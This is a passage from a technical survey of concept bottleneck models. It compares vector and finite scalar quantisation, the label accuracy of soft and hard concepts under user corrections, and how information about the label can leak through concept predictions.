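The rotation adds no measurable training time. It can fail when the vectors are close to zero, because the angle between z and the code can then exceed 90 degrees, which turns the gradient too far. The paper misprints the rule for copying as e − (q − e), where e is the encoder output and q is the code. The correct form is e + (q − e).

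#### Finite scalar quantisation

Mentzer and colleagues remove the learned codebook. Their encoder usually outputs fewer than ten numbers. The model squeezes each number into a fixed range, rounds it to a whole number and passes the gradient through the rounding step unchanged. With five allowed values, for example, an output of 0.9 becomes 2 × tanh(0.9) = 1.43, which rounds to 1. Four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 allowed values give 1,000 combinations, which serve as the codes.

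The grid is fixed, so its codes don't have to be trained to follow the encoder's outputs, and the codebook and commitment losses are unnecessary. The task loss alone encourages the encoder to spread its outputs over the grid, because using more distinct codes carries more information. Most of the models used close to 100% of their codes. In an image generator with about 1,000 codes, the fixed grid gave an FID of 4.53, against 4.51 for vector quantisation, which used 81% of its codes. Across tasks, the fixed grid was between 0.5% and 3% worse on the main measure. Vector quantisation was slightly better with small codebooks but worse with large ones.

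When the number of levels L is even, the definition in *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* gives one value too many. It lets each number take every whole value from −L/2 to L/2, which makes nine values when L is 8. Mentzer and colleagues' code shifts the range by half a step to get eight.

With two levels per number, finite scalar quantisation becomes a layer of thresholded yes/no concepts with a straight-through gradient. Mentzer and colleagues found that fewer than five levels gave poorer images, and they recommend at least five. More levels suit concepts that come in degrees, such as the size of a bird or the severity of a bone spur. They suit colours less well, because rounding puts the values in an order and brown does not lie between black and yellow.

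### Do the codes mean anything?

Even with these remedies, the codes have no names. Van den Oord and colleagues compared the codes of a speech model with phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, after training the model without phoneme labels. They mapped each of the 128 codes to its most likely phoneme out of 41. This mapping gave the right phoneme 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for a random code. The codes clearly contained some information about phonemes, but reading them as phonemes would be wrong about half the time.

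Mentzer and colleagues found no evidence that individual image codes stand for fixed visual concepts, whether the codes came from a learned codebook or a fixed grid. Meaning seemed to depend on combinations of codes and on how the decoder uses them. This is a serious obstacle for a concept bottleneck, because users need to know what a code means before they can correct it.

Several 2026 papers on language models nevertheless call their codes concepts. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict both the next word and a code for the next stretch of text. The model uses product quantisation, which cuts each vector into S segments and gives each segment its own codebook of N codes. For example, eight segments with 64 codes each would need 512 stored codes but allow 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, combinations. The segments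 resemble the one-hot groups of Gutheil and colleagues, where each group represents a property such as beak colour.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of the same kind. It predicts probabilities for the codes in each codebook and passes on the average of the codes, weighted by those probabilities. This average is differentiable, so the prediction needs no straight-through estimator. In concept-bottleneck terms, the model is soft. The part that produces the words also receives the encoder's hidden states directly, so the bottleneck isn't strict either.

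*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) uses codes to explain an existing language model. It freezes the model, learns a codebook that can rebuild the hidden states of one layer, and then groups the words assigned to each code so that a reader can inspect them. But the frozen model's predictions do not pass through the codes, so changing a code would not change the output.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) comes closer to readable codes. It turns written reasoning into images, converts the images into codes, and trains a text-recognition network to read the codes back as text. To use more of the codebook, it adds random noise to each vector before choosing the nearest code. The text shows what a sequence of codes stands for, so readers can check the model's reasoning, but it does not give each code its own meaning.

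## What hard concepts cost in accuracy and gain under intervention

When concepts have names and annotations, researchers can train soft and hard bottlenecks on the same data and compare their label accuracy before and after a user corrects some of the concepts. In the most recent comparison (Park, November 2026), hard concepts lowered label accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and corrections helped soft and hard models about equally. Modelling how the concepts depend on one another made a much larger difference.

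### The cost in label accuracy

Park trained the concept predictor and the label predictor jointly, used the same image network for every model on a dataset, and chose each model's settings by label accuracy on validation data. The soft model passes concept probabilities to the label predictor. The results are averages over ten runs, or five for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Per-concept accuracy, soft | Per-concept accuracy, hard | Label accuracy, soft | Label accuracy, hard |
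|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 95.20% | 95.15% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.42% | 85.41% | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.44% | 84.39% | 39.3% | 38.0% |

Hard concepts left per-concept accuracy almost unchanged. The gap in label accuracy on CUB is about equal to its standard error, so it may be due to chance, but the gaps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more than five times their standard errors.

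The concept lists may explain why the datasets differ. CUB's annotated concepts identify the species, so a soft model has little to add. The CIFAR annotations come from an image-text model, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 concepts alone are not enough to predict the label. Graded probabilities can make up for some of the missing information, either by expressing real uncertainty about a concept or by leaking information about the label, but label accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two effects.

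Park does not name the gradient estimator used to train the hard baseline, but it was probably straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. The set-up follows Vandenhirtz and colleagues, who trained their hard baseline with that estimator and got a similar label accuracy on CUB, 67.7%.

#### A test with straight-through rounding

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the plain straight-through estimator to train the hard version of its model, CREAM. CREAM lets its designer specify which concepts may influence each other and each label. The soft version passes on concept probabilities, and the hard version rounds them to 0 or 1. The paper compares them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, with a complete list of 11 concepts and a list of 8 that leaves out the seasons.

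| Concept list | Per-concept accuracy, soft | Per-concept accuracy, hard | Label accuracy, soft | Label accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 concepts | 98.1% | 96.7% | 92.4% | 91.3% |
| 8 concepts | 99.1% | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

With the complete list, the hard version is 1.4 points less accurate than the soft version on concepts and 1.1 points less accurate on labels. But the soft version computes each concept from eight numbers and the hard version from three. In a separate experiment on the soft version, Kalampalikis and colleagues found that using more numbers per concept gave equal or slightly better accuracy, so this difference may account for part of the gap.

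With the short list of eight concepts, the small gap in accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of hard concepts. A classifier given the true values of all eight reaches only 60%, because several classes have the same concept values. Both versions of CREAM reach 92% with a side channel, an extra path that carries information from the picture to the label without passing through the concepts. The side channel stays continuous even when the concepts are hard.

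#### When the soft model sets an unfair standard

Kalampalikis and colleagues also trained an ordinary soft bottleneck on the short list, without a side channel. It reached 91.2%, far above the 60% that the true concepts allow. Two hard models, a stochastic one and one that predicts the concepts in sequence, reached 57.7% and 52.3%. Nearly all of the gap of more than 30 points between the soft and hard models is accuracy that the eight concepts could not have supplied.

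Their bird results show a milder form of the same problem:

| Model | Per-concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft | 80.9% | 73.8% |
| Stochastic, hard | 90.3% | 70.6% |
| One after another, hard | 94.2% | 67.0% |

The soft model predicts the species best and the concepts worst. About one in five of the 112 concepts is present in the average photograph, so a model that always predicted "absent" would get about 80% of them right (about 90% on the full list of 312 attributes). The soft model's concept accuracy is 80.9%, barely above that baseline. A user who wants to read the concepts might reasonably prefer the model with the lowest label accuracy.

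*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of model with annotated concepts on CUB and on two collections of photographs with labelled object parts. It reports that hard models often lose label accuracy and that they are more difficult to optimise.

### Do corrections help hard models more?

There is good reason to expect this. If a soft model's probabilities encode extra information about the label, a correction destroys some of that information, as with the cats and dogs. A hard model's label predictor has only ever received zeros and ones, and a correction also supplies a zero or a one.

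Park's direct comparison of soft and hard models under correction covers models trained with some of the concept annotations missing. A simulated user corrects the most uncertain concept first, then the next, and the measure is label accuracy averaged over the whole series:

| Dataset | Annotations missing | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 30% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| CUB | 70% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
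| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 44.9% | 44.2% |

The hard model is slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 and slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100. CREAM's hard and soft versions also responded similarly to corrections, with the soft one doing a little better.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues the opposite, that hard models respond worse to interventions. It says a hard model cannot recover from concept errors without enough corrections, because discrete values leave no room for soft adjustments. This is true of a model that makes one hard choice per concept, since rounding turns both 0.51 and 0.99 into 1. But Vandenhirtz and colleagues average the label prediction over 100 draws, and a concept with probability 0.51 is absent in about half of them. The final prediction therefore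 reflects the uncertainty, even though their label predictor receives only zeros and ones.

Hard concepts have a clearer advantage over bottlenecks that carry more than one probability per concept. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector, which it blends from a "present" vector and an "absent" vector. In Park's experiments the vectors have 16 numbers each:

| Dataset | Embeddings, no corrections | Hard, no corrections | Embeddings, average under correction | Hard, average under correction |
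|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 69.6% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.8% | 68.8% | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.4% | 38.0% | 44.3% | 45.2% |

The embedding model is more accurate until the user starts correcting its concepts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model's design includes training on corrected concepts, and Park left that step out, as Vandenhirtz and colleagues had.

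Park also tested a label-free model, which learns its concepts from an image-text model and passes on continuous activations. On CIFAR-10, both it and the hard model started at about 87%. After 50 corrections in random order, the hard model had risen to 89.3% and the label-free model had fallen to 77.8%. The two models differ in more than hardness, because the label-free model never trains on yes/no annotations. Correcting it therefore means replacing one activation with another, and no value is obviously right.

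### Dependencies between concepts matter more

Park's main intervention experiment compares three models that all use binary concepts:

| Model | CUB, no corrections | CUB, five corrections | CUB, average | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard | 67.3% | 76.8% | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
| Stochastic | 69.9% | 87.5% | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Latent class | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |

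After five corrections on CUB, the latent class model is 20 points more accurate than the ordinary hard model. Averaged over the whole series of corrections, the gap is only 3 points, because every model is close to 100% for more than a hundred of the later steps. Few users would correct that many concepts, so the accuracy after five corrections is more useful.

The 20-point difference comes mainly from how the models use a correction. It cannot come from hard concepts, because all three models have them. In the ordinary model, a correction changes only the concept that the user sets. The latent class model also uses the correction to update its probabilities for the kind of bird, which in turn updates every other concept.

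Suppose the model has two latent classes, which it considers equally likely for this photograph. In the first, the main colour and the crown are each yellow with probability 0.9, and in the second with probability 0.1. Before any correction, the crown is yellow with probability 0.5. When the user confirms a yellow main colour, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the first class to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

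The probability of a yellow crown becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The update is exact and needs no sampling. In Park's timings with ten latent classes, processing a correction of ten concepts in 512 photographs took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

At the same step, the stochastic model moves the corrected concept's logit and shifts the others according to their correlations. This requires solving an optimisation problem for each photograph, which took 0.7 to 1.2 seconds in the same test. On both CIFAR datasets, the model's label accuracy fell after the first few corrections. Park attributes the drop to large shifts in the logits of very uncertain concepts, which could move other logits in the wrong direction.

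*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* provides a cleaner test of how much dependencies between concepts contribute. The experiment froze an entire hard model trained on CUB and added a small module that predicts how the concept logits vary together. Average label accuracy under correction rose from 95.5% to 96.8%, or to 97.0% when the module was also trained on simulated corrections. The concept and label predictors did not change, so the gain cannot come from better concepts or a better gradient. Training the module without simulated corrections took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original model.

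#### Why CUB flatters these models

All birds of a species share the same annotations in CUB, so at most 200 combinations of the 112 concepts occur. A model of dependencies can learn these combinations, and a few answers can then rule out most of them. Park reports that the probability each model gives to a photograph's complete set of correct concepts has a geometric mean of about 30% for the latent class model and 6 in 100 million for the ordinary hard model. If each bird were annotated individually, the combinations would be more varied and five answers would probably rule out a smaller share of them.

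Accuracy also depends on the order in which concepts are corrected. Each correction goes to the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, so a model with more reliable probabilities also gets a better order. In a separate set of runs, the stochastic model reached 87.9% after five corrections in this order and 76.1% in random order. The latent class model still had the best average under random order, so a better order is not its only advantage.

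One intervention can also correct several concepts at once. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that on CUB, correcting about 20 whole groups of concepts, such as all the tail colours, helped CREAM about as much as correcting 90 single concepts.

#### Users who make mistakes

Most experiments assume that the user is always right. Park also simulated users who give the wrong answer 10% or 20% of the time. For the ordinary hard model, average label accuracy on CUB fell from 96.0% to 92.9% and 83.0%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 81.9% to 75.1% and 66.6%. The last figure is lower than the 68.8% the model achieves with no corrections. The model gets 85% of the CIFAR-10 concepts right by itself, so a user who is right 80% of the time will often replace a correct value with a wrong one.

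The corrections on CUB helped a great deal, although by that argument they should have hurt as well. The model gets 95% of the concepts right there, and even the better user gets only 90%. The corrections probably helped because the user and the model make different kinds of mistakes. The simulated user's errors are scattered at random over the concepts, so the correct answers outweigh them. The model's errors are more likely to occur together and to point to a similar species.

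The latent class model can check an answer against the others. With 20% wrong answers on CUB, its accuracy averaged 82.3% when it treated every answer as correct and 93.7% when it allowed for the error rate. The ordinary hard model cannot do this check, and allowing for errors improved its accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on CUB, from 83.0% to 75.5%.

### The 2022 study that made the case for hard concepts

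Much of the argument for hard bottlenecks comes from Havasi and colleagues, who reported far larger differences than Park did. They measured all-correct concept accuracy on CUB and the MIMIC-III hospital records.

| Model | All concepts correct, birds | Label accuracy, birds | All concepts correct, hospital | Label accuracy, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
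| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The soft joint model with λ = 0.01, the weight that Koh and colleagues used for the birds, identifies the right species in 82% of the test photographs but gets the full list of concepts right in 0.1% of them, or about six of 5,794.

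The collapse may be less dramatic for single concepts. If errors were independent, a model with 94% accuracy on each concept would get all 112 right in only about 0.1% of photographs (0.94^112 ≈ 0.001). Such a model would make nearly seven mistakes per photograph, but it is not obviously broken. Reporting both per-concept and joint accuracy would have shown whether most of the individual predictions were still right.

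When the user corrected concepts, the soft models with sequential or joint training got worse, and they still mispredicted labels after the user had supplied every concept. The hard models and the soft model with independent training improved. This conflicts with Park's results, where the soft joint model gained as much from corrections as the hard one. The studies differ in their image networks, order of corrections and method of choosing λ, and neither study shows which difference is responsible.

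#### Predicting the concepts one after another

Havasi and colleagues blamed the lower label accuracy of hard models on two weaknesses and proposed a remedy for each. The first is that the concept predictor treats the concepts as independent. Suppose a beak is either brown or black, with equal probability. An independent predictor gives each colour a probability of 0.5, so a quarter of its draws have both colours and another quarter have neither. The label predictor in a soft model can learn to recognise the pair (0.5, 0.5), but in a hard model it receives these impossible combinations as input.

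The autoregressive model avoids them by predicting the concepts in a fixed order, each from the photograph and all earlier concepts. Once it has sampled "brown", it can give "black" a probability near zero. In the table, this raises all-correct accuracy on the birds from 68.0% to 81.4% and label accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%.

If the user corrects the tenth concept, the later ones adapt automatically, but the first nine don't, because the model draws them before the tenth. To account for this, the model draws many complete sets of concepts with the tenth fixed at the user's value, and weights each set by the probability it assigns to that value given the set's first nine concepts.

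Vandenhirtz and colleagues later found a smaller benefit from the autoregressive model. They gave every model the same image network and a linear label predictor. On CUB, the autoregressive model beat the ordinary hard model by 0.4 points in per-concept accuracy and 1.5 points in label accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly worse on both. Drawing the concepts in sequence also made it 15 times slower at prediction.

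#### Adding concepts without names

The other weakness is an incomplete concept list. A side channel of extra yes/no concepts without annotations addresses this. The label loss trains these concepts through a score-function gradient estimate. Unlike CREAM's side channel, this one is also hard.

When Havasi and colleagues withheld some of the concept groups, the autoregressive model with a side channel predicted labels about as well as a soft joint model. The model can also predict without the side channel, using a small network to guess the side channel's extra concepts from the named ones. Its accuracy then dropped to that of a model that never had a side channel, which suggests that the extra concepts carried information missing from the named ones.

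Corrections to the named concepts still worked. On the hospital records, they helped as much as in a model trained on the full list. On the bird data, they helped less when only one or two groups of concepts were named, but the difference soon disappeared as the list grew. The side channel makes the model less interpretable, because nobody knows what the extra concepts mean and a user cannot correct them.

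Both remedies lengthen training. Multiplying the reported time per epoch by the number of epochs gives these approximate totals:

| Model | Birds | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 53 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Hard | 2.1 hours | 9 minutes |
| Hard, autoregressive | 4.6 hours | 58 minutes |
| Hard, autoregressive, side channel | 4.9 hours | 2.6 hours |

### What else differed between the soft and hard models

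The 2022 bird results do not isolate the effect of hard concepts because the hard and soft models also differed in other ways. The hard model used independent training, while the soft models with the best label accuracy used joint training. The hard model's label predictor had a hidden layer of 200 units, while the soft models used a single linear layer. The hard model also trained for 150 epochs, compared with 60 for the soft models.

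With independent training, the soft model scored 48.1% and the hard model scored 68.0%, even though both trained their concepts on the same objective. Hardness therefore cannot have caused the 20-point gap. The longer training is the most likely explanation.

The hospital results support this. Both models trained for 20 epochs with networks of the same size, and both got all the concepts right for 38.7% of the records, so the hospital data are better for measuring the effect of hardness. The hard model's label accuracy is 0.7 points higher than the soft independent model's and 1.4 points lower than the soft joint model's with λ = 1. The models in the second comparison were still trained differently, but the 1.4-point drop is close to Park's figures for CIFAR.

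Comparing numbers across papers is even riskier. The ordinary hard model scores 79.5% on CUB in the work of Havasi and colleagues, which used Inception v3 as the image network, and 67.3% in Park's, which used the smaller ResNet-18. That 12-point difference is far larger than most of the effects being studied.

### The missing comparison of gradient estimators

Each of these studies compares different kinds of bottleneck but uses at most one method to pass the label gradient through the hard ones. The results therefore cannot show whether a hard bottleneck loses accuracy because discrete values carry less information or because the straight-through gradient is inaccurate. If the gradient is the cause, a better estimator could recover some of the lost accuracy.

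Nobody appears to have published a study that varies only the estimator in a concept bottleneck. Jang and colleagues made this comparison for other networks in 2016, and their design would also work here. They trained the same handwritten-digit models with Gumbel-Softmax and five other estimators, picked the best of six learning rates for each estimator on validation data, and used one-hot values in every final test. Three of the estimators needed an extra step to normalise their variance before they became competitive, so a comparison without such steps would have favoured the simpler methods.

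For a concept bottleneck, the experiment could use CUB with one image network, one linear label predictor and the same sampled yes/no concepts throughout. Only the gradient of the label loss would change:

| Gradient for the concept predictor | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| None (stop-gradient) | Whether the label loss improves the concepts at all |
| Plain straight-through | How well the simplest estimator does |
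| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | How the usual choice compares |
| ReinMax | Whether removing part of the bias helps |
| Flipping each concept in turn | What an unbiased gradient with little noise achieves |

The last method is computationally feasible here because the label predictor is a single layer. All five methods would have to minimise the same loss, which should be the average loss because the flipping method described earlier estimates its gradient. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead average the label probabilities before taking the logarithm.

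The study should also vary the weight λ. When λ is large, the concept loss dominates and the five models should end up nearly alike, whereas an inaccurate gradient can damage the concepts more when λ is small. For each λ, the study should report label accuracy, both measures of concept accuracy, the accuracy of the worst concept, and label accuracy after a few corrections.

Measuring each estimator's bias during training would help explain the results, and with only ten concepts the program could do this directly by summing over all 1,024 combinations. It would also help to remove the annotations from some of the concepts, because the estimators matter most where their gradients are the only training signal.

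Such a study needs more runs than usual. In Park's experiments, the hard model's label accuracy on CUB had a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. With that much variation, a study would need about 40 runs of each estimator to detect a true half-point difference between two of them four times out of five. On CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points, eight or nine runs of each would be enough.

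## Whether hard concepts can still leak information

Researchers accept the lower label accuracy of hard concepts largely because they expect hard concepts not to leak information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) states the common view that leakage "occurs when soft labels are used". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) goes further and says that hard models have no leakage by definition.

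Their hard models, however, are protected both by binary concept values and by training the two parts of the model independently, so the label loss never reaches the concept predictor. A hard bottleneck trained jointly with a straight-through estimator is protected only by the binary values.

### Definitions and measures

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as information about the label that is in the soft concepts but missing from the hard ones:

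leakage = H(label | hard) − H(label | soft, hard)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits, given the quantities after the bar. If the label predictor receives only hard values, those values replace the soft ones in the formula. Knowing the same values twice adds no information, so the leakage is zero for every hard model, however wrong its concepts are. This definition is useful for comparing a soft model with a hard one, but it cannot measure leakage through the hard values themselves.

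The paper uses one symbol for both hard predictions and annotated concepts, and the second reading gives a different measure. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, adopt that reading explicitly:

leakage = H(label | true) − H(label | predicted, true)

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, all of which have fur. A model predicts a hard value of 1 for "fur" for every cat and 80% of the dogs, and 0 for the other dogs. The true value gives no information about whether an animal is a cat or a dog, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. But a predicted 0 identifies a dog, which lowers the average uncertainty to 0.89 bits. The predicted concept therefore leaks 0.11 bits, even though it is binary and 90% accurate.

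This measure can also miss leakage, because it can never exceed H(label | true). On CUB, the full list of true concepts already identifies the species, so the measure must be close to zero for any model, including the soft model from Havasi and colleagues that got every concept right in only 0.1% of photographs. The measure is also hard to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare the two losses. Some of their estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

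Parisini and colleagues score each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score is the label information in the predicted concept minus the label information in the true one, divided by H(label), with negative results set to zero. For 200 equally common species, H(label) is 7.64 bits. A CUB concept that is present in 20% of species gives 0.72 bits about the species. If the predictor instead marked the concept as present in an arbitrary half of the species, the prediction would give 1 bit and score 0.036. But a concept that is truly present in half the species already gives 1 bit. If the predictor marked an unrelated half instead, the score would be zero, even though the prediction would be wrong half the time.

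*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage by comparing two linear classifiers that predict the label, one trained on predicted concept values and the other on true values. Any advantage from using the predicted values counts as leakage. The comparison starts with the concepts whose true values are least correlated with the label, then adds the others one at a time and averages the leakage across these steps. This also works for hard values, provided that a linear classifier can decode the leaked information from them.

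None of these measures distinguishes a code from an ordinary mistake. The dogs without "fur" may be short-haired breeds whose fur is hard to detect. One could test this by training a second copy of the model with the label gradient blocked and checking whether the same mistakes appear.

### How the label loss rewards a wrong value

In the running example, the three concept values have label losses of 1, 0 and 4. Suppose the annotation for this photograph is the first value. The second value is then wrong, but it gives a better label. With the exact gradient, joint training minimises

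π₁ + 4π₃ − λ ln π₁

The third value only adds to the loss, so its probability goes to zero. For λ below 1, the minimum is at π₁ = λ. With λ = 0.1, the model gives the annotated value a probability of 10% and the wrong value 90%. Argmax picks the wrong value for any λ below 0.5. If a stop-gradient removes the label loss, only the last term remains and π₁ goes to 1.

This calculation assumes that the label predictor is fixed and that the concept predictor can output any probabilities for the photograph. It also assumes that the true concept value leads to a worse label than a false one, which can happen when the concept list is incomplete or the label predictor is too simple. Parisini and colleagues found that in soft models, removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, and giving a linear label predictor a non-linear task increased it in seven of nine.

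*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy problem to show how much an incomplete list of concepts can matter. Three independent numbers are each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the label is 1 if at least two are positive. The model has concepts for the signs of only the first two. If those signs agree, they determine the label, and if they differ, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the true concept values allow at most 75% accuracy. A jointly trained soft bottleneck exceeded 90% whenever λ was 0.1 or less.

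A hard bottleneck could reach 100% label accuracy on this problem by outputting the label in place of the first concept. That concept would then be wrong 25% of the time. If a user corrected it on every example, label accuracy would fall to 75%.

### What a hidden code would cost

A soft model can leak without making a single concept error. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, one model's label accuracy matched that of a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other's dropped by 67 percentage points. This cannot happen in a hard model with perfect concepts, because its values are identical to the annotations. A hard model can leak only if some of its concept values are wrong, but there may be too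 few of these errors to notice.

Identifying one of the 200 species in CUB requires log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits, so eight binary concepts are enough for an arbitrary code. If a model used eight of its 112 concepts this way and half of those values were wrong, it would make four errors per photograph, lowering per-concept accuracy by 4/112, or about 3.6 percentage points. This calculation illustrates the available capacity, and nobody has measured such a code in a trained model.

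If the other 104 concepts were predicted perfectly, per-concept accuracy would be 96.4%. The basic model in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* matches this figure, so per-concept accuracy alone cannot rule out such a code. All-correct accuracy would reveal the code, because an arbitrary eight-bit code matches the annotations for only about one species in 256. The basic model got every concept right in 36.4% of photographs. The average leakage score of Parisini and colleagues would reveal much less, rising by only 0.003 if each of the eight concepts were present in 20% of species.

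A model rarely needs to encode the whole label. Suppose 20 pairs of species have identical annotations on a list of 112 concepts. The model can separate each pair by reversing one concept for one of the two species. If all species are equally common, this adds about 0.09 points to the per-concept error, the same as the standard deviation between runs of Park's hard model on CUB. Label accuracy could rise by as much as 10 points, because the model would otherwise have to guess within each pair.

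Hard codes raise the concept loss more than soft ones during training. In the fur-and-tail example, a soft code lowered the joint loss for any λ below about 30. For a hard code based on a threshold, the predicted probability of fur would have to fall from 0.92 to just under 0.5 for every dog. Averaged over cats and dogs, this adds 0.30 to the concept loss and takes at most 0.69 off the label loss, so the code lowers the joint loss only for λ below about 2. If the model samples its concepts, the code is also unreliable, because a dog with a probability of 0.49 still gets "fur" about half the time. Even so, the λ of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for the birds is far too small to stop such codes from lowering the joint loss.

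### Evidence for and against

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage "may always be an issue", whatever form the concepts take. In their clearest experiment, which used soft concepts, a model predicted whether handwritten digits were odd or even from only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a dataset with no fours or fives. The concept probabilities gave 69% accuracy, although the true concepts would allow only 50%. Thresholding should remove this leak, since an accurate concept predictor would then output 0 for both concepts on every image.

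Their evidence on hard concepts comes from a different experiment with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They generated random concepts by adding up the pixels with random weights and recording whether the sum was below a random threshold. The concepts had no intended meaning, yet their binary values predicted whether a digit was even. The predictions improved as the number of concepts grew, and soft versions of the same concepts always predicted better.

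This shows that a set of binary values can carry more information than a person would expect. The hard values were the true ones, so it does not show that predicted values carry more information than true ones. By Makonnen and colleagues' definition, the leakage is zero. The task also suited these concepts. All the weights were positive, so each concept roughly measured the amount of ink, and 0 and 6 tend to contain more ink than 1 and 7.

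Makonnen and colleagues cite this work in saying that leakage also happens with hard concepts, "albeit weaker". Their own experiments use only soft concepts and synthetic data, so they add no independent evidence.

#### Tests that found no leakage

Parisini and colleagues measured leakage in hard models on three synthetic datasets and found scores not significantly different from zero. These models were trained independently, so training did not push their concept predictors to encode the label.

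Park's tests are more relevant, because a task gradient does reach the concepts in the latent class model. In the first test, Park retrained each model after shuffling the concept annotations across the training images, so they no longer described the pictures. Any label accuracy above chance must then come from something other than the concepts' meaning. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the latent class model and the ordinary hard model both scored 1.0%. The stochastic model scored 5.0%, and the label-free model, which uses continuous activations, scored 65.3%.

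The strictness of this test depends on λ. Suppose four of the shuffled concepts, each present in half the images, encode the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a predicted probability of 0.95 for each intended value. This adds about 3.3 to the summed concept loss and reduces the label loss by about 1.7, so the code lowers the total loss only when λ is below about 0.5. Park searched over λ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At λ = 1, the code would raise the total loss, so a chance-level score there would be little evidence about what happens at 0.1.

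In the second test, Park replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values. This raised the ordinary hard model's label accuracy from 86.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.0% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100. A model that relied heavily on a hidden code should have become less accurate. But Parisini and colleagues point out that a model can improve with corrections and still leak, because the benefit of correcting ordinary mistakes can outweigh the harm of losing the code. In Park's experiments with random corrections on CIFAR-10, both hard models lost some accuracy once nearly all 143 concepts had their true values. Leakage might explain this drop, or the label predictor might have had less training on complete sets of true concepts.

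Park's results for different values of λ support the same conclusion. Lowering λ from 3 to 0.1 added about 0.4 wrong concept values per picture, which could encode extra information about the label. But label accuracy rose when concepts were corrected, whereas leakage usually lowers it.

#### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training objective does not create a bottleneck. The concept loss requires each part of the representation to predict its concept, but does not prevent that part from encoding other information. In the extreme case, one continuous number could encode the whole photograph.

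Hard values weaken this argument but don't refute it. Each concept can carry at most one bit, so 112 concepts can carry up to 112 bits, and the architecture doesn't force those bits to keep their intended meanings.

The paper's experiments test this on images whose concepts leave out factors that the label depends on. The table shows what share of the uncertainty about the missing factors the representation removes, along with the label accuracy. The minimal model, which Almudévar and colleagues propose, is a soft model with a penalty on extra information.

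| Model | Missing factors, MPI3D | Label accuracy, MPI3D | Missing factors, Shapes3D | Label accuracy, Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100% |
| Autoregressive, hard | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.4% | 29.7% |
| Stochastic, hard | 24.3% | 24.2% | 21.8% | 29.7% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

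The hard models' binary values probably carried very little extra information, because these models predict labels no more accurately than the minimal model with no measurable extra information. Hard models seem to leak as much as soft ones by the first measure, but label accuracy is the better guide here. The first measure uses the continuous representation before the model turns it into binary values, and the label predictor never receives that representation.

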